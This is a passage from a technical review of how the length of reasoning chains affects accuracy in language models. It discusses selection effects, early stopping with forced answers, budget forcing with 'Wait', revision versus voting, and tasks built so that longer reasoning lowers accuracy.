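The best length differs from problem to problem. Marjanović and colleagues stress that their results aren't evidence against letting models reason for longer on hard problems, and Hassid and colleagues agree. In Hassid and colleagues' tests, models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest third of the maths questions as on the easiest third.

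Length matters most on questions that a model solves only some of the time. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, divided maths questions into three groups by how often three Qwen3 models solved them. On questions solved more than 75% of the time, accuracy stayed high at nearly every length, with a slight drop among very long chains. On those solved at most 25% of the time, it stayed low. Only the middle group had a clear peak, near the average length of the model's right answers or slightly below it. DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar pattern when Marjanović and colleagues had it multiply numbers. It was always right with up to six digits and almost always wrong with more than twelve, whatever the length of the chain. With seven to eleven digits, accuracy rose and then fell as the chains got longer.

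This is partly arithmetic, because if a model always gets a question right, its long chains can't do worse than its short ones. The position of the peak in the Qwen3 results may also partly reflect how He, Zhou and colleagues measured length. They measured every length relative to the right answers to the same question, which tends to place right answers near the middle of the scale, especially when there are only a few of them. Still, the main point seems sound, and it means the same model can show a large effect of length on one benchmark and almost none on another.

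Right answers aren't always shorter than wrong ones. On the hardest third of the science questions in Hassid and colleagues' data, the right reasoning chains were as long as the wrong ones or slightly longer. QwQ's right chains averaged 11,100 tokens, and its wrong chains averaged 10,600.

### How an early mistake can make a chain both long and wrong

Sampling many answers to one question holds the question constant but not the content of the reasoning, although Su and colleagues write that it holds all factors other than length constant. In one sample, the model may choose a good method early and finish quickly. In another, it may choose a bad method, get stuck, try something else and eventually give a wrong answer. The second chain of reasoning is longer because the model made a mistake.

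Comparing long and short answers to the same question can show a strong relationship between length and accuracy even when length has no effect. Suppose a model writes 100 chains for one question. Sixty start well and have a 90% chance of being right, while the other forty contain an early mistake and have a 20% chance. Within each group, the chance is the same at every length. Chains with an early mistake usually turn out long, because the model uses extra tokens trying to recover.

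| | Short chains | Long chains |
|---|---|---|
| Good start | 50, of which 45 right | 10, of which 9 right |
| Early mistake | 10, of which 2 right | 30, of which 6 right |
| All | 60, of which 47 right (78%) | 40, of which 15 right (38%) |

Short reasoning chains are right twice as often as long ones, a larger gap than most of those Hassid and colleagues found. But once we know how a chain starts, its length doesn't help predict whether it is right.

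In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepScaleR. They found that longer responses were less accurate, both overall and on individual problems. After reading responses of different lengths, they concluded that the long ones were less accurate because they typically contained a serious mistake early on.

They also tested whether the start of a chain affects the final answer. They kept only the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of wrong responses, had the model continue from there, and compared its accuracy with that of a fresh start on the same problem. The more of the wrong response they kept, the more accuracy fell. For most wrong responses, keeping just the first 20% lowered accuracy significantly, so much of the loss arose before these chains had become long. A stricter test would also continue from the first 20% of right responses,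 to check that the drop comes from the mistake and not from resuming a partial chain.

The experiment doesn't show that early mistakes explain the whole relationship, and two of the paper's examples suggest that continuing after correct work can also cause errors. In one, the task is to count the perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5. The shorter response correctly answers 8. The longer one also finds these eight, the squares of 5, 10 and so on up to 40, but then checks the result by listing every square up to 45² = 2025, leaves out the divisibility condition, and answers 44. In the other, a line must touch a circle at exactly one point. The longer response derives the correct equation for the line, then derives it again with misread coordinates and continues with the wrong version.

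Marjanović and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-R1 produces long, wrong chains of reasoning in two ways. Sometimes it takes a wrong path and keeps trying until it gives up, and sometimes it finds the right answer, wrongly rejects it while checking, and ends with another. In the first case, the length results from the model's difficulty with the problem, but in the second, the extra reasoning causes the error. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by sorting finished chains by length. Length also doesn't seem to be the best warning sign of a wrong answer, because in Hassid and colleagues' data, wrong chains usually contained more abandoned attempts than correct chains of similar length.

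### Choosing a short chain or shortening a long one

If all one wants is to pick a good answer from several, the cause doesn't matter. *First Finish Search* (2025) makes the case with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new information:

Pr(right | short) = Pr(short | right) × Pr(right) / Pr(short).

In the example above, 47 of the 62 right chains are short, so the chance that a short chain is right is 0.758 × 0.62 / 0.60 ≈ 78%. Picking a short chain therefore raises the chance of a right answer from 62% to 78%, even though length has no effect on accuracy. *First Finish Search* assumes that wrong chains are almost never short, which would make nearly every short chain right. This assumption is too optimistic, because in Hassid and colleagues' results the shortest of 20 chains was wrong on 17% to 40% of the maths problems.

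Hassid and colleagues based a method on this pattern. A model starts several chains at once, and the program stops them all once the first one or the first three have finished. With three, it takes the majority answer. On maths, this version beat ordinary majority voting at every budget they tried and took up to 33% less time. Using only the first chain to finish worked well with few samples, but with more, ordinary majority voting overtook it for three of the four models.

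None of this shows that a given long chain would have been right if it had been shorter. In the example, if an experimenter could shorten all 40 long chains without changing how they start, 15 would still be right and overall accuracy would stay at 62%, because the early mistakes would remain. Picking short chains helps because it avoids the chains with those mistakes.

Training models on short reasoning chains doesn't settle the question either. Hassid and colleagues had QwQ write ten chains for each of 1,000 questions, then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the shortest, the longest or random ones. Average maths accuracy was 57.9% after training on the shortest chains, 56.3% after random ones and 56.0% after the longest. The difference is small, and because they picked the chains by length, the short set probably contained more correct solutions.

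He, Zhou and colleagues instead rewarded Qwen3 models for being both correct and brief. Accuracy improved on a notable share of the questions that the smallest model had solved only some of the time. In a longer run with a larger model, answers got shorter but then began to lengthen again, mainly because the wrong ones grew. This training can change which methods a model tries as well as how long it spends on them, so an improvement doesn't show that the old chains were too long. An experimenter can find out whether a chain went wrong by continuing only by stopping it earlier and seeing what the model would have answered.

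## Stopping one chain of thought at different points

To see what a model would have answered partway through a chain of thought, an experimenter copies the chain up to that point, adds the marker that ends the reasoning, and writes the opening of an answer box for the model to fill in. The original chain continues unchanged. Repeating this at regular intervals gives a series of forced answers to compare with the original chain's final answer. Lanham and colleagues cut chains short like this in 2023, and *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a version for reasoning models.

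Because the early and final answers share the same beginning, a bad start can't explain a difference between them, as it can when researchers sort finished chains by length. If a chain gives the right answer when stopped at token 1,000 and the wrong one at token 4,000, the model lost the answer somewhere in between. (Or the first answer was a lucky guess, which turns out to matter a good deal.)

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, start from two probabilities at the same point t of a chain. One, π(t), is the chance that an answer forced at t is right. The other, Φ(t), is the chance that the final answer will be right if the model goes on. The accuracy gained by stopping at t is

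π(t) − Φ(t),

so stopping helps only when the first is larger. Take two chains that each have a 50% chance of ending right. If the answer available now is right 75% of the time in one and 25% of the time in the other, stopping gains 25 points in the first and loses 25 in the second. A tool that only predicts whether a chain will end well can't tell them apart. Its forecast won't drift downwards as a warning either, because an accurate forecast already allows for whatever the rest of the chain is likely to do.

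### How often a model loses a right answer

In their main test, Zhou, Rong and Lin ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the 500 problems of MATH-500. They set a limit of 4,096 tokens and forced an answer every 512 tokens. If a chain gave a correct answer by token 2,048, they went back to the first point where it did, regardless of how the chain ended. The model then wrote four new continuations from each of the resulting 379 points.

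The forced answer was right at all 379 stopping points. The continuations from those points ended with the right answer 96.4% of the time, so continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, give or take about 1.5. At 348 of the stopping points, all four continuations ended with the right answer.

The losses were concentrated in a few problems. Nearly half came from the 12 points, out of 379, whose chains had originally ended wrong. New continuations from those 12 points kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the rest.

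A larger sample gave a similar rate. The model answered 367 of the harder problems eight times each, and in 100 of the 2,936 chains (3.4%) it had a right answer at an early checkpoint and a wrong one at the end. Ten problems accounted for 40% of these chains. Further reasoning helped more often than it hurt, since 249 chains had no right answer at any early checkpoint but ended with one.

Finding the points where a model is right requires an answer key. *VERS* (2026) reports a test of stopping when four forced answers in a row agree, which a program can detect without a key. This typically happened after about 540 tokens. Making the model stop and answer there lowered accuracy by 3.9 points compared with letting it continue, and by 7.1 points on questions where the agreed answer was wrong.

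### A misleading hint

Zhou, Rong and Lin also tried to make the model abandon a right answer. At 90 of their points, they added a remark to the chain, written as if the model had found an error, that gave a wrong answer as the correct one. The wrong answer was usually one the model had given to that problem before. Otherwise, it was the right number plus one.

The model was right 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately after the remark, and it gave the planted answer 64.4% of the time. If it could continue reasoning, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the remark. The model evidently went back to its earlier working, which was still in the text.

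A second remark claimed there was a mistake but named no other answer. It was slightly longer than the first, yet answers forced right after it were still correct 91.7% of the time. The forced answers therefore depended far more on what the remark said than on the few tokens it added, which is hard to reconcile with the strict version of the added-computation account. The hint also shows that a forced answer can be a poor guide to the chain's final answer. A program that stopped this model because its current answer looked wrong, or kept the planted answer because it looked settled, would have missed the correct answer the model was about to reach.

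### Why accuracy can fall when no answer gets worse

Many graphs show accuracy falling at long budgets, even though continuing a chain rarely turns a right answer into a wrong one. One common kind of graph plots the accuracy of forced answers only among the chains still running at each budget. The chains that finish early are mostly right, so accuracy among the remaining chains can fall as they drop out.

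Zhou, Rong and Lin illustrate the effect with a small example. Four chains are running and three have the right answer, so accuracy is 75%. Two of those three then finish. One of the two remaining chains is right and the other is wrong, so accuracy among running chains falls to 50%, though no answer has changed.

In general, let A(T) be 1 if a chain's forced answer at budget T is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let τ be the length at which the chain finishes, and M(T) the average of A(T) over the chains that reach T. Then for a later budget T′,

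M(T′) − M(T) = E[A(T′) − A(T) | τ ≥ T′] + (E[A(T) | τ ≥ T′] − E[A(T) | τ ≥ T]),

where E[… | …] is the average over the chains that meet the condition after the bar. The first term covers only chains that are still running at T′, and it is the change in their own answers since T. The second term is the effect of changed membership. It compares two groups at the same budget T: the chains that will last until T′, and all the chains running at T. In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is 50% − 75% = −25 points. The identity always holds exactly, because it just adds and subtracts the same average.

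The table shows the results of applying it to six models. Changes are in percentage points, summed over the four 512-token intervals from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The problems are from MATH-500 except where marked.

| Model | Change in accuracy among running chains | From changed answers | From changed membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
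| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 4,096 to 16,384 tokens | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

Wherever accuracy fell, it fell because the set of chains being measured had changed, and the answers of the chains still running improved on balance. The last row is less certain than the others because the margin of error on its 7.9-point gain includes zero.

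The gains of 8.5 and 20.0 points are each a sum over four intervals, with fewer chains in each successive interval, so neither is the improvement of any single group. In the final interval, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's chains that were still running lost 0.7 points, which is well within the margin of error. The 7-billion-parameter model's chains lost 2.5 points between 1,536 and 2,048 tokens, just before the period in the table.

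Selection also distorts comparisons that don't force answers partway through a chain. When Zhou, Rong and Lin sorted the smaller model's chains by length, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every extra 512 tokens. Among chains that finished on their own, accuracy fell by only 2.4 points. Most of the decline came from chains that reached the token limit.

Changes in which chains are averaged can't explain every falling accuracy curve, though. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), Zhou, Ling and colleagues made all chains run to the same length by adding "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish, so none dropped out of the average.

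### Why other studies found larger losses

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, had reached a much more negative conclusion in June. They forced an answer after every line break and counted further reasoning as harmful if any of these answers was right and the final one was wrong. Most of their tests used five models that take images as well as text, on six benchmarks that include diagrams and geometry problems. Further reasoning was harmful in about 10% of cases on average. For two text-only models, Qwen3 and InternS1, the rate was 20–22% on GPQA science questions and 33% on AIME 2025. Stopping Qwen3 at its first right answer would have raised its AIME accuracy from 58.3% to 91.7%.

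Some of these losses look real. In one case, the model correctly counted six bricks in a picture, then wrote that two were missing on the right and changed its answer to five.

But forcing an answer after every line gives a model many chances to be right by accident. Qwen3's AIME chains averaged 372 steps, and far fewer are enough for a lucky answer on multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses independently among four options at ten points has a 1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94% chance of being right at least once. If its final answer is then wrong, the chain counts as harmful, although the model never knew the answer. Forced answers at neighbouring points are in fact far from independent, so the inflation must be smaller than this. Still, Zhou, Rong and Lin found that forcing answers every 256 tokens instead of every 512 raised the number of lost answers from five to seven in the same 240 chains.

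Caldarella and colleagues reply that if luck were the explanation, models would lose correct answers most often on multiple-choice questions. Instead, among questions that a model got right at some point, it lost the answer on 24% of the free-form ones and 11% of the multiple-choice ones. This is a fair argument that luck isn't the whole explanation, but the two formats contain different questions, and the free-form ones may be harder.

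Caldarella and colleagues also report that once a chain has been right, its chance of staying right falls to about 20% after roughly 100 further steps. This is probably largely a selection effect. Their models' chains averaged 17 steps, so very few can have run for another 100, and those that did were probably going badly. Of all the chains that were right at some point, about 87% ended right. The overall harmful rate avoids the selection effect because it compares each chain with itself, but they didn't separate how much of the fall to 20% came from chains changing their answers and how much from shorter chains dropping out.

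In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) stopped each chain about every 256 tokens. To reduce the effect of luck, they sampled 16 forced answers at each stop and recorded the share that were right. They tested six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on maths, science and programming, with 16 chains per question. On average, accuracy was 9.0 percentage points lower at the end of a chain than at its best point, and 64% of the reasoning tokens came after that best point.

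The accuracy at the best stopping point is still partly luck, because it is the highest of many noisy measurements. Suppose a model's true chance of answering correctly is 50% throughout a chain. A typical chain on the science questions has about 22 stopping points, and with 16 answers at each, the highest measured accuracy would average about 73%. The chain would appear to lose 23 points when nothing had changed. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong add no such error, so the inflation across a whole benchmark is much smaller, but it isn't negligible. Guan and colleagues calculated that their 9.0-point loss, measured with 16 answers per point, would have been 11.1 points with only four. It would presumably shrink further with more than 16.

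Chains that finish early can't produce this loss, because each chain is compared with itself. However, Guan and colleagues didn't split any falling curve into its two parts, and their graph of how answers change late in reasoning includes only the chains long enough to reach that stage.

The choice of task explains at least as much of the disagreement as the choice of method. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took correct answers from partway through five models' chains of thought and counted how often later answers from the same chain were wrong. The table lists these rates beside the losses that Guan and colleagues measured.

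| Benchmark | Loss from a chain's best point to its end, average of six models | Later answers wrong after a right one, range over five models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 1.8 points | 2–5% |
| AIME (harder maths) | 4.9 points | 1–10% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 12.4 points | 8–18% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 17.0 points | 6–19% |

On MATH-500, these figures are close to the 3.6 points that Zhou, Rong and Lin found. The larger averages come from science and programming, which they didn't test. Multiple-choice science questions are easier to get right by guessing, so luck may also explain part of the gap between tasks. But luck doesn't explain everything, because Nguyen and colleagues also forced eight answers at each of several random points in a chain, on selected models and benchmarks, and accuracy fell between earlier and later points by more than they expected from random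 variation in the answers.

### The most that early stopping can gain

A perfect stopping rule would check each forced answer against the answer key and stop the chain at the first correct one. Zhou, Rong and Lin applied this rule to chains they had set aside for testing. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model, with 39% fewer tokens. Each gain amounts to only two chains, out of 110 for the smaller model and 80 for the larger, so both are rough estimates.

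Rules that have to work without the answer key did worse. None of the 44 that could be tested on the smaller model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Stopping as soon as two forced answers in a row agreed saved 42% of the tokens, but accuracy fell to 65.5%. On this benchmark, the main benefit of early stopping is that it saves tokens.

The other studies show more room for improvement. In Guan and colleagues' data, full reasoning gave 72.3% accuracy, and choosing the best stopping point for each chain separately gave about 81%. Choosing the best single token limit for all 16 chains on a question gave 76%, and choosing only between full reasoning and none for each question gave 73%. Chance high points in individual chains raise the 81% figure, but they mostly average out under a shared limit. A shared limit also misses real differences between chains, so the true ceiling is probably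 between 76% and 81%.

Nguyen and colleagues used their perfect rule to choose among 12 token limits for each question. This beat full reasoning by 6 to 10 points on maths and science, 3 to 13 on programming, and 5 to 19 on factual questions. One of the two factual benchmarks has only two possible answers per question, so at least one of 12 attempts is more likely to be right by luck there than on the other benchmarks.

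### Small models and forced answers

The evidence that right answers are rarely lost comes from maths problems and models with at most 8 billion parameters. The other studies used larger models and more varied tasks, but none tested a current flagship model. Most of Zhou, Rong and Lin's chains also had a limit of 4,096 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. When they raised the limit to 16,384, the share of chains that hit it fell from 44% to 11%, and the share that were right early and wrong at the end rose only from 2.5% to 3.3%. They found no lost answers on AIME 2024, but only 12 of the 120 chains had a right answer early, so the true rate of loss among such chains could be as high as 25%.

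A forced answer also may not be one the model would have given on its own. Zhou, Rong and Lin cut off 160 chains and closed the reasoning without opening an answer box. In 69% of cases the model gave no final answer within 220 tokens, and tended to resume reasoning instead. When it did answer, its answer and the forced answer were either both right or both wrong 86% of the time. Many of the right answers that a model later loses may therefore be guesses it would never have offered without being forced. The losses are also often temporary. In about 10% of chains, a right forced answer turned wrong at some point, but most of those chains were right again by the time the model finished.

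## Forcing a model to keep reasoning

Researchers can also make a model continue its chain of thought past the point where it would have stopped. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual method, called budget forcing. A reasoning model writes a special token when it has finished reasoning. In budget forcing, a program deletes that token, adds "Wait" and lets the model continue. The program can repeat this each time the model writes the token, and can insert the token once the chain reaches a set length. When every chain runs to a set length, none drops out of the average by finishing early.

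In one of their examples, the model had to count the r's in "raspberry". It spelled out the word, skipped one r and concluded that there were two. After the program added "Wait", the model reread the question, spelled the word again and found three.

### The case for longer reasoning

Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. The trained model solved 15 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 (50.0%) without forcing and 17 (56.7%) with it. The gains levelled off after "Wait" had been added about six times, and blocking the token that ends the model's reasoning too often could send it into repetitive loops.

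The added word seems to matter. When the program blocked the end token twice without adding anything, accuracy stayed at 50.0% on AIME, and fell from 93.0% to 90.2% on MATH-500 and from 57.6% to 55.1% on GPQA Diamond. When it added "Wait", the three scores were 53.3%, 93.0% and 59.6%. These differences are small, and the reasoning chains may have differed in length too, but the results don't suggest that extra tokens improve accuracy regardless of their content.

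The best-known graph from *s1* shows accuracy rising steadily as reasoning gets longer. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Guojun Wu, 2025) attributes most of that rise to the short end, where the program cuts off chains before the model has solved the problem. Adding "Wait" to prolong the reasoning raised accuracy much less. In three runs on AIME 2024, adding it twice raised DeepSeek-V3 from 28.3% to 30.0% and Qwen2.5-72B from 15.6% to 18.9%, and left R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at 77.8%. That last model kept the same answer about 98% of the time, and more than half the time it repeated its response word for word after the second "Wait". The second "Wait" could also undo a correction. When asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model chose 9.11, switched to 9.8 after the first "Wait", and returned to 9.11 after the second.

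### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, made models reason at much greater length. They tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. In one setting, they varied how many times the program added "Wait". In the other, they fixed the number of reasoning tokens at values from 256 to 16,384, adding "Wait" as often as necessary and ending the reasoning at the limit.

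In the first setting, the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K was 82.2% with its ordinary chains, which averaged 385 tokens. It rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. The test has 1,320 questions, so neither change is due to chance. On MATH-500, the same model's accuracy rose by about 1.5 points when its chains grew from 2,657 tokens to 4,983. At about 16,100 tokens, its accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 83.2% without forcing.

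These results don't conflict with those of Muennighoff and colleagues. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at about three times the model's ordinary reasoning length and was lowest when chains were more than 40 times that length. The decline occurred when a program repeatedly forced a small model to keep reasoning about a school maths problem, until the chain was as long as a short book chapter.

In one of the paper's examples, a family adopts 7 kittens, and its two cats then have 21 and 12 more. With a minimum of 256 reasoning tokens, the model answered 40, the correct total. With a minimum of 2,048, it also reached 40 but kept reconsidering, and finished with "I think I've spent enough time on this. The answer is 33." That total leaves out the adopted kittens, a mistake the model had already found and corrected earlier in the chain.

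### Is the early gain an illusion?

Ghosal and colleagues suggest that each added "Wait" makes the model's answers more varied without improving its reasoning. In their account, a little more variety helps a model whose usual answer is wrong, because it will sometimes reach the right one. With too much variety, its answers spread so widely that few are right.

They put this in a simple model. The answer y is a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ_π and variance σ_π², the spread of the answers. The reward for y is also a bell curve, centred on μ_r with variance σ_r². Let D be the distance between the two means and s = σ_r² + σ_π² the sum of the variances. The expected reward is the integral of the product of the two curves, which works out as another normal density:

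E[r] = (1/√(2πs)) · exp(−D²/(2s)).

To find the peak, take the logarithm and differentiate it with respect to s:

∂ ln E[r]/∂s = −1/(2s) + D²/(2s²) = (D² − s)/(2s²).

This is positive while s is below D² and negative above it, so the reward is highest when σ_r² + σ_π² = D². If the reward variance alone is at least D², the aim is already good enough that extra spread only does harm. With a reward variance of 1, the formula gives these values:

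| Spread variance | Expected reward at distance 3 | Expected reward at distance 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.399 |
| 8 | 0.081 | 0.133 |
| 99 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

At distance 3, spreading the answers raises the reward to about 18 times its starting value, but spreading them further lowers it. The peak is still only a fifth of what a steady model with the right aim would earn.

The bell curve is a poor match for maths problems because it gives partial credit for close answers, whereas 39 kittens is as wrong as 33. When answers are either right or wrong, extra spread helps only on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong. If the extra spread keeps the answers in the same order of likelihood, the right answer's probability on those questions can't rise above 50%.

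Suppose, for simplicity, that the smallest model always got 82.2% of the GSM8K questions right and the other 17.8% wrong. To gain 5.1 points from random scatter alone, it would need to correctly answer 29% of the questions it had been failing and still get all the others right. Random scatter would rarely do this, because the answer can be almost any number. The gain is much easier to explain if the model sometimes finds a real mistake, as in the raspberry example.

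Ghosal and colleagues support their account by measuring entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers vary more. On GSM8K, the smallest model's entropy rose from 0.23 with ordinary chains to 2.79 at 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy was improving, then to 3.0 as accuracy fell.

This shows that the outputs became more varied, but entropy doesn't measure whether the probability moved towards right answers or wrong ones. A model that starts correcting an error in half of its attempts also becomes more varied, even though it has improved. The last figure is also odd, because accuracy was still 78.3% when entropy reached 3.0. A model that is right that often could only have such high entropy if its wrong answers were spread evenly over more than a thousand possibilities per question. The measure probably also counts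 differences in wording, in which case it isn't measuring the spread that the formula describes.

A better test would look at the model's most common answer after each "Wait". That answer would be right more often if the model were correcting its mistakes, but would stay the same if its answers were only becoming more varied. Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers at each stage, as this test requires, but used them to measure entropy. Greater variety is a reasonable explanation for some of the late decline, but the claim that the early gains are illusory goes well beyond the evidence.

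### Text the model would not have written

The main objection to all these experiments is that forcing makes the model continue from text unlike anything in its training. A model that has learned to stop after checking its answer has had little training in continuing past that point, and adding "Wait" strongly suggests that something is wrong. Accuracy may fall because of this suggestion and the unfamiliar text rather than because the reasoning is longer.

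Forcing a model to keep reasoning can make its answers worse. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), forced restarts lengthened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning on AIME 2024 from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000, while accuracy fell steadily. The paper attributes the fall to second-guessing, since such models already check their own work before they stop. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025), adding "Wait" to prolong the reasoning lowered 55 of 64 quality scores across eight models.

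Forcing a model to keep reasoning can help, depending partly on whether it stopped too soon. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) describes models that reason less when the prompt contains a lot of additional text. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of these shortened chains of reasoning made both tested models more accurate on olympiad problems.

Zhou and colleagues, in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tested two 32-billion-parameter models to answer the objection. In one model, accuracy fell with length about as much among naturally long chains as among forced ones, so they concluded that forcing didn't cause the drop. But naturally long chains tend to come from harder questions, which could explain their lower accuracy. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, it reports 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right on a set of 60 problems.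 That would be a net loss of 55 right answers, but only about 33 answers were right at 12,000 tokens, and the reported accuracy falls by only 0.9 points.

Training a model to reason at different lengths is more informative, because long chains are then no longer unfamiliar. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow instructions such as "Think for 2048 tokens". The model earned 1 for a right answer and lost 0.0003 for every token by which it missed the target. Its accuracy on maths rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the length between 512 and 3,600 tokens. It also beat budget forcing by 20 to 25 points at 512 and 1,024 tokens, but budget forcing mostly cuts chains off at those lengths, so the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of "Wait". The range of lengths is too short to show whether accuracy would eventually fall.

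Longer chains can be less accurate even when the model isn't forced to keep reasoning. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares versions of the same model after reinforcement learning with different pressures on length. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B trained with one of these pressures scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while a version trained without it scored 19.5% with over 12,000. The versions differ in more than length because each was trained differently. Still, unfamiliar text can't fully explain why accuracy falls, though it probably makes accuracy fall more steeply in forced chains.

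Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether budget forcing would work better on models trained with reinforcement learning. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin et al., 2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-4B after further training in which no answer could exceed about 4,000 tokens. Even with a limit of 64,000 tokens, the trained model wrote only about 5,000 per AIME problem, while the original model averaged about 27,000 and scored 30 points higher. Adding "Wait" up to four times did not improve the trained model's score on AIME, but raised it by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 on programming problems.

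Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that the training changed how the model reasons as well as when it stops. That is plausible, but forcing the model to continue added fewer than 3,000 tokens, far too few to match the length of the original model's chains. The original model's AIME accuracy rose from 9% with a limit of 8,000 tokens to 79% with a limit of 64,000, but the lower limit cut off 95% of its chains and the higher one only 7%. Much of the gain therefore came from letting the model finish, which is very different from forcing it to continue after it has finished.

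### One long chain or several short ones

A budget of 16,000 tokens is enough for one very long chain or about 40 ordinary ones on GSM8K. Ghosal and colleagues compared these two uses with the smallest model. Taking the most common answer from separate chains raised accuracy by 10.1 points over a single ordinary chain, to about 92%, whereas using the same budget to extend one chain with repeated "Waits" lowered it by 11.8 points.

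This is good evidence about how to allocate tokens, but not about how a chain's length affects its accuracy, because voting doesn't lengthen any chain or add serial depth. Voting cancels out occasional mistakes, but it fails when the most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. To get such questions right, the model has to build on or correct its earlier work.

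In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) had models revise earlier attempts instead of continuing after "Wait", and found the opposite of Ghosal and colleagues. With equal token budgets, revision beat voting among separate attempts in 43 of 45 comparisons across five models with at least 20 billion parameters. Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% on AIME 2025 with six successive attempts and 30.0% with six separate ones. However, each attempt was limited to 4,096 tokens, which is short for AIME. A separate attempt that ran out of tokens was lost, while a revision could continue from where the last attempt had stopped. On the science questions, where the limit probably mattered less, three of the five models gained at most about four points from revision.

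Models that keep revising their answers also tend to stop producing new ones. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati et al., 2026) tracked three models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, over repeated rounds of revision. In 53.8% of cases, the model settled within four rounds on a set of similar answers that it was unlikely to leave. Some of these sets contained only wrong answers, even though the same model could solve the question on another attempt. Alternating between two different models helped them move on to other answers, and found right answers to 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than separate attempts did.

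Tests on newer models have had mixed results. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, allowed up to 131,072 tokens for a single answer, which mostly avoids the problem of short limits. On 60 hard maths problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76.7% with one answer, 80.0% when it criticised and revised that answer, and 86.7% when it wrote three answers and chose between them. The last method used nearly twice as much computation as revision, so the comparison favours it. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 51.7% with one answer and 50.0% with either of the other methods. On tasks that involved operating apps, regular self-review lowered DeepSeek's success rate from 48.7% to 34.4%.

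Models may need training in revision to benefit fully from it. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model to write a program, check it and revise it over several rounds. They then ran 16 of these sequences in parallel, each with up to 16 rounds, and submitted the program that passed the most of the model's own checks. That program was correct as often as at least one of 16 ordinary attempts was. The process used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem.

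## Tasks on which longer reasoning leads to wrong answers

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, set out to build tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. Their simplest questions need almost no reasoning. In one, you have an apple and an orange, a friend tells you in a riddle that there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a Navel, and you must say how many fruits you have. The answer to every question in this set is 2.

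"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from Anthropic; o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 from OpenAI; and the open-weight models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It varied reasoning length in two ways.

In the requested-length design, the prompt gave the model a budget of up to 16,384 reasoning tokens and told it to use all of them. OpenAI's models had low, medium and high settings instead. Where possible, models were also tested with reasoning switched off. The models didn't match their budgets closely, but all of them wrote more when the budget was larger. Every question was asked at every budget, so harder questions or reasoning that started badly can't explain a difference between budgets.

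In the natural-length design, the prompt didn't mention length. Each model answered every question five times, and Gema and colleagues compared accuracy from the shortest answers to the longest. This design has the same weakness as Hassid and colleagues' comparison of twenty chains, because an early mistake can make a chain both long and wrong.

### Counting to two

Mathematical distractors, like the 61%, appeared in 2,500 counting questions, and snippets of Python code appeared in another 2,500. Each question had one to five distractors.

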